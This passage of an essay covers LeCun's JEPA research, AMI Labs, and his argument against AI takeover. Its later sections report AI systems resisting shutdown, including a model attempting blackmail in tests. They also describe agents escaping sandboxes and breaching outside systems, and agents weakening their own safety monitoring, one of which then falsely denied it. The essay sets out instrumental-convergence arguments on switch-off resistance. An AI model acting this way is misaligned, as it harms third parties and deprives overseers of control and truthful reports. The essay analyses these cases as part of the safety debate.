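The setting λ controls how much weight each part gets, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend 0.05. The core of the method takes about 50 lines of code. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under certain assumptions, the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution to aim for when nobody knows what the representation will be used for later. Roughly, an uneven distribution spreads some features out and compresses others, and a later task may depend on a compressed one.

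LeJEPA reached 79 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, with a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder. That is lower than the 86.1 percent the V-JEPA 2 paper reports for DINOv2, an older Meta model, though DINOv2 used a more elaborate classifier and much more training data.

The paper's result on galaxy images matters more to AMI Labs. LeJEPA models trained only on a small collection of these images classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and its successor, which had learned from vast numbers of ordinary photographs. Nobody has internet-scale data from steel mills, so a company that wants to model one needs a method that learns from small, specialized collections. However, galaxy images are very different from the data that thousands of industrial sensors produce.

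Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero returned to the theory in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a May preprint. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), a group of late-May preprints from LeCun's circle proved that JEPA has the right target and showed that current models are still brittle. These findings are compatible, because a proof about what an ideal JEPA would learn doesn't guarantee that a real one will learn it.

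In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg fails in practice to produce the round cloud, an isotropic Gaussian, and that the two halves of the loss conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, a representation's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction half of the loss ties the two together. Their replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, drops the independence requirement. It matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet after 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This weakens the claim that LeJEPA's design is provably optimal, but not the case for JEPA in general, since PolarReg improves the same kind of system.

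LeCun and Balestriero challenged LLMs more directly in a study posted on 29 October 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that they say they have shown that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If that holds up, it supports LeCun's view that size can't make up for the wrong training data. LeCun has argued for this view for years, so the result would be more convincing if it came from someone who hadn't.

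### The company and its money

LeCun intended AMI Labs to turn this research into systems for industrial processes with thousands of sensors, for robots, and for wearable assistants. On its website, AMI Labs adds health care to the list and says it wants to work where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". LeCun also promised to publish the research and to give customers a supplier of advanced AI that was neither American nor Chinese.

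LeCun doesn't run the company day to day. In a LinkedIn post that Bort quotes, he said he was executive chairman and announced that Alexandre LeBrun would be chief executive. LeBrun had been chief executive of Nabla, a health-care AI company, and Smith reports that he remains its chairman and chief AI scientist. Nabla gets first access to AMI's world models in return for its partnership. Michael Rabbat, one of the two contact authors on the V-JEPA 2 paper, also joined, so AMI has some of the people behind Meta's best result as well as the idea.

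In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion, according to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026). The round valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. Meta is a partner but is not among the named investors. Two of the five lead investors, Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions, are American, and so is Nvidia, which also backed the round. AMI is based in Paris and can still offer itself as a European supplier, but it depends more on American money than that pitch suggests.

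### The 12-month forecast

LeCun told the Financial Times over lunch in December 2025 that "baby" versions of his systems would appear within 12 months, so they are due now.

AMI Labs appears to have released no model by early December 2026. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, written in August, describes the output up to then as theory papers, with no weights (the trained numbers that others need to run a model) and no demonstrations. The company's updates page still had a single entry, the launch announcement. The theory isn't purely the company's own, since Klindt used computers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York, for the May preprint.

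If "appear" meant that outsiders could try something, the forecast has failed. LeCun may have meant prototypes inside the company. He told the BBC in July that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial applications in 2027, which implies that some kind of model exists. But nobody outside the company can check how good it is, so he deserves little credit for the forecast even if he meant internal prototypes.

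His other statements about timing don't help in judging the forecast. FutureSearch reports that he told Wired at the launch that AMI would release its first models "quickly", but has also suggested there might be no product for about five years. Both could be true if the first models are for researchers. FutureSearch's own median forecast for the first public model, product or programming interface is May 2028, with an 80 percent range from March 2027 to January 2031. Although the forecaster admits to believing in LLMs, a first release in 2027 or later seems a reasonable guess given what LeCun told the BBC.

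### Secret products and open research

In September, Rabbat told a conference panel that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and was not publicly discussing its product plans, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Even a company that supplies training data to world-model developers said it knew little about how they would use the data.

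The company can publish its methods without telling competitors which customers it is pursuing. Keeping those names private therefore doesn't break LeCun's promise of open research, even though he complained about secrecy at American labs. He has kept part of that promise by continuing to publish papers with his collaborators, including unflattering results about how brittle current models are.

The website also promises open source, but AMI has done less on that so far. Meta published the code for V-JEPA 2, and FAIR under LeCun often released trained models along with its papers. AMI had released no weights by August. Being open about theory is easy because theory has little commercial value on its own. The promise will be tested when AMI has a model that customers would pay for, since that was when openness came under pressure at Meta.

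### The generative rivals

World Labs, the startup of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has more to show. On 1 September 2026 it introduced Atlas, a world model that generates the kind of output LeCun says is not worth generating. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single network trained on text, images, video and 3D data. From one or more pictures, it can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video with precise camera control. It can also reconstruct a real place in 3D from a few photographs and build simulated scenes for training robots. World Labs had opened it to developers by November, according to the newsletter issue headlined *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

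LeCun has not changed his mind about predicting pixels, which he dismissed as a false problem at a computer vision conference in September, according to the headline of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. But Atlas weakens his broader claim that generative methods don't work well on visual data, because a model that keeps a scene consistent in three dimensions as the camera moves has learned a good deal about space.

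It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that generation is a poor way to choose actions. Keeping a room consistent is a different skill from predicting what happens when a robot pushes a shelf, and in its announcement World Labs offers Atlas to robotics mainly as a way to build simulations. The V-JEPA 2 team's comparison with Cosmos remains more relevant, though it is now a year and a half old and did not include Atlas.

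The JEPA approach also has a drawback that could matter to AMI's intended customers. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, would probably want to see what the model predicts before letting it open a valve. A person can watch a generated video and notice that a cup has passed through a table, but a JEPA's prediction is a list of numbers that, as *From Generation to Simulation* points out, neither people nor ordinary software can read. Engineers can train another network to translate the numbers into pictures or sensor readings, but then they have to trust the translation as well.

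## His argument that AI will not take over, and the incidents of 2026

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be smarter than people, but he doesn't expect them to take over. He explained why on The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025. He had already made most of the argument in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. It comes down to four claims:

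- Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, "any more than horns do", as he and Zador wrote.
- People have that wish because they evolved as a social species. LeCun points out that orangutans, which don't live in groups, don't show it.
- Nobody would build such a drive into a machine, and it wouldn't arise by itself.
- Safety is therefore an engineering problem, which people will solve by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines and cars.

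Most of his critics accept that intelligence and ambition are different. They disagree with him about whether a machine needs ambition to be dangerous and whether gradual improvement will come fast enough.

### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun wants to make machines safe with a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system uses a world model to predict the outcome of each plan it considers, and it rejects any plan predicted to violate a guardrail, a constraint that engineers set in advance. It then carries out the remaining plan that it predicts will best accomplish the task.

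His example is a robot that has to fetch coffee while someone is standing in front of the coffee machine. Suppose it considers four plans:

| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Push past | 20 seconds | 0 meters |
| Squeeze by | 28 seconds | 0.3 meters |
| Go around the table | 35 seconds | 0.9 meters |
| Wait for the person to leave | 90 seconds | 2 meters |

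A robot that only minimized time would push past. A guardrail requiring a distance of at least 0.5 meters allows only the last two plans, and the robot goes around the table.

A guardrail is stricter than a penalty because no saving of time can outweigh it. In 2019 LeCun spoke of adding "safeguard terms" to the objective, which would let the robot trade safety against speed. If engineers added a 10-second penalty to any plan that came within half a meter of the person, pushing past would count as 30 seconds and would still beat going around the table.

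Now suppose the world model fails to predict that the person will step back, and the real distance on the route around the table is 0.4 meters. The robot comes too close even though its check worked as designed. The guarantee is only that the robot won't carry out a plan that it *predicts* will break a rule. It doesn't cover wrong predictions, or anything the engineers left out, such as spilling hot coffee on the dog.

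Engineers can allow for some error. If they knew the model was never off by more than half a meter, they could require a predicted distance of 1 meter, and the robot would wait. In a factory, they might well be able to measure how large the model's errors get. Measuring that is much harder in a stranger's kitchen, or any other place that wasn't in its training data.

LeCun agrees that people can get around the safeguards on LLMs, and sees this as a reason to change their design. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said that gaps in an LLM's training make it impossible to guarantee its behavior. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026) reports that he repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October and admitted that building a system that checks its constraints before acting isn't simple. He is right that such a check is safer than relying on training alone. But developers can also put checks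 between an LLM agent and the outside world, so the advantage of his design depends on how well it predicts consequences.

### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a machine can be dangerous without any wish to dominate. He argued about it with LeCun on Facebook in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward is for delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot could prevent this by pressing a button that switches off the person.

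Suppose the delivery is worth 1 point and the person has a 1 percent chance of switching the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Pressing the button is the best plan, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and gain power, because both help it reach the goal.

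LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying that someone would build cars without brakes, which nobody would do. The arithmetic also supports him. If the robot loses 0.02 points for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth only 0.98, so the robot leaves the person alone.

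But somebody has to think of that penalty beforehand. LeCun answered that engineers could add new terms whenever bad behavior appeared, and he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks. Russell replied that Facebook's engineers weren't stupid, yet they had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the example unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

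By the end they agreed that designers will get objectives wrong and must be able to change them. LeCun suggested that they differed only over the risk of someone accidentally building a very powerful machine whose bad objective nobody could change. Russell's argument is stronger, because it also applies to corrections. A machine that scores plans by its present objective will usually achieve less of that objective if people change it, so it has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun could add a guardrail against resisting correction, but engineers would have to define that properly too.

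In their 2019 exchange, neither Russell nor LeCun showed how likely the danger is. Russell's example proves that a harmless goal can make harmful behavior the best plan, and LeCun's penalty shows that designers can sometimes prevent this. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later rightly complained that they should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, or to result from training.

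### Who writes the guardrails?

LeCun set out his design most fully in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A part of the system called the intrinsic cost scores how bad each situation is, and the system acts to keep that score low over time. He suggested that the intrinsic cost might include something like pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at seeing people happy.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write this function so that the result is safe. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he pointed out that a machine built to avoid running out of power has a reason to secure its own supply, whether or not people agree. A drive to be kind is even harder to write, because someone must turn kindness into code. LeCun's paper gives no method, so Byrnes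 imagined one in which people label videos for signs of happiness and a network learns to score new scenes. The network might give a very high score to a machine that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin so that they praised it all day.

Byrnes also argued that a planner will tend to find the mistakes in its own scoring. Suppose the coffee robot considers 1,000 shortcuts that would all pass 0.3 meters from the person. Its world model predicts this correctly for 990 of them, which the robot rejects, but wrongly predicts that the other ten respect the half-meter limit. Any of those ten is faster than going around the table, so the robot chooses one and breaks the limit, even though its model was 99 percent accurate.

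LeCun appears not to have replied to Byrnes. A friendlier response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objections, which implies that the original design needs changing. The best defense of LeCun's design is that many useful guardrails don't require a theory of kindness. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, can measure pressure and temperature, and engineers already know roughly which values are dangerous. The design therefore looks most promising for the industrial customers AMI Labs wants.

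It looks much less promising for a general assistant, which would need a guardrail against harm. Even the half-meter rule is too crude, because it would stop the robot from handing anyone the coffee. Engineers could make an exception for handing things over, but then they would need another for a cup that is too hot, and perhaps another for a person who has asked for it anyway. Physical injury is also a poor test of harm, since surgeons injure patients to help them and a swindler can harm people without touching them. If engineers train a network to recognize harm instead, the guardrail is only as reliable as that network.

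LeCun has also given different answers about whether a machine's objectives may be changed. In 2019 he wrote that objectives "must be updatable". The 2022 paper says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can alter it and the machine's behavior can't drift. He may mean that engineers should lock it while the machine runs and revise it between versions. That would be sensible, but it would help little if the first version were already powerful enough to do serious damage.

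### Jet engines, and the other two Turing Award winners

LeCun often compares AI with aviation. In 2019 he wrote that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) that he went further in Seoul, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards. He thinks progress will come gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and seize control.

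The comparison works only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Bengio said in the 2019 exchange that as systems grow more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. He also suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell wasn't. This seems fair. An airline industry can survive one crash in a thousand flights for a while, but nobody would be able to investigate a successful AI takeover and learn from it.

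Aviation also became safe with a great deal of outside supervision, and LeCun credits both engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a stricter comparison when he resigned, writing that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Someone can agree with LeCun that safety is an engineering problem and still think the labs fall far short of the standards of other dangerous industries.

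Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are far more worried than he is. Bengio said in September that humanity is "losing control" of AI, and he wants safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He regards autonomous agents as the central threat. He sounded similarly worried in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

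Bengio's remedy is closer to LeCun's than their quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio wants to build a model with no goals of its own that makes honest predictions about the world and could oversee more powerful agents. LeCun's world model is also only a predictor until someone gives it an objective. But Bengio wants to keep the predictor separate from the agent it checks, while LeCun would have the agent check itself. Bengio's arrangement seems safer if the agent is likely to exploit errors in its own model, though a separate predictor can be wrong too.

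On 13 October, the day after LeCun spoke in Seoul, Hinton and Bengio joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment rules for AI and keep a register of serious incidents. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, reports that they also want developers to show that AI systems are safe before connecting them to the internet. These are engineering measures, so LeCun can't easily use his comparison of AI to jets to reject them. Anyone who admires aviation safety should want a register of incidents.

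LeCun has an answer to the fear that people can't control something smarter than themselves. At Davos he said that politicians have staff who are smarter than they are, and that the same is true of professors. These examples show that intelligence alone doesn't put anyone in charge. But staff depend on their salaries, can go to prison, and can't copy themselves a thousand times. LeCun would say that machines also lack the ambition that staff have, which brings the argument back to Russell.

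### The rogue agents

In January LeCun called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster". In July about a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported similar incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

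In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about all this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many labs didn't understand cybersecurity. In Seoul he said much the same about attacks on South Korean financial firms, and added that AI may eventually favor defenders because they have more resources and can share what they learn.

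Some people who don't share LeCun's calm agree with his diagnosis. An OpenAI safety researcher also named poor cybersecurity that week as a main reason AI might do great harm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also argues that "rogue" is misleading because it makes software sound like a person, but still treats the incidents as serious.

But LeCun's explanation supports a good deal of Russell's argument. If the agents did exactly what people asked and still broke into another company, an ordinary task can lead to serious harm without any wish to dominate. In 2019 LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, but by his own account in 2026, some of the world's leading AI companies had built safeguards that didn't work.

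OpenAI has since published cases that are harder to blame on a sandbox. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. On 20 October the company described two newer cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. LeCun had already given both his October interviews, so his "zero concerns" didn't cover these two cases, but they don't fit his description of agents doing exactly what people asked.

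### Amodei and effective altruism

LeCun blames much of the alarm on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into work on AI risk. He told Forlini that it was "super toxic" and that its followers in the labs suffered from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but LeCun said he was "totally into" Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement that is now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

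At VivaTech in June, French Tech Journal reports, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared people who would block AI because it is dangerous with those who resisted the printing press. That comparison fits chatbots better than agents, which can break into another company's computers. He told the Davos audience that the real danger was a few companies controlling everyone's information, which is a reasonable worry.

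Amodei's family connections have no bearing on whether a machine would resist correction. They also don't explain why Hinton, Bengio and Russell are worried, and Russell made his argument years before Anthropic existed. LeCun's better point is that executives who warn that AI could kill everyone are frightening the public, though this matters much less if the warnings are true.

### What the incidents mean for his argument

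The published accounts don't suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake, so they don't contradict LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. His claim that dangerous drives won't arise by themselves looks weaker. Fortune noted in January that Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail engineers in some of the company's tests to avoid being shut down, although nobody had programmed it to protect itself. One possible reason is that LLMs learn from text written by people, who have such drives. LeCun could fairly reply that this is another reason not to build agents out of LLMs.

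The incidents most weaken LeCun's assumption that developers will be competent. His argument requires them to install good safeguards before their machines become powerful, and in 2026 several leading companies failed to do so. He can still say that the failures were small and that the companies will learn from them, as they are to some extent. But aviation engineers learned from crashes because investigators found the causes, and OpenAI couldn't explain why its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

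None of this tests objective-driven AI, because all the agents were based on LLMs, but some of the same problems would probably remain. If engineers gave LeCun's system a guardrail against weakening its monitoring without permission, the system would still have to decide what counts as permission, which is what OpenAI's agents got wrong. A flat ban on touching the monitoring would be safer, but engineers would have to think of it in advance.
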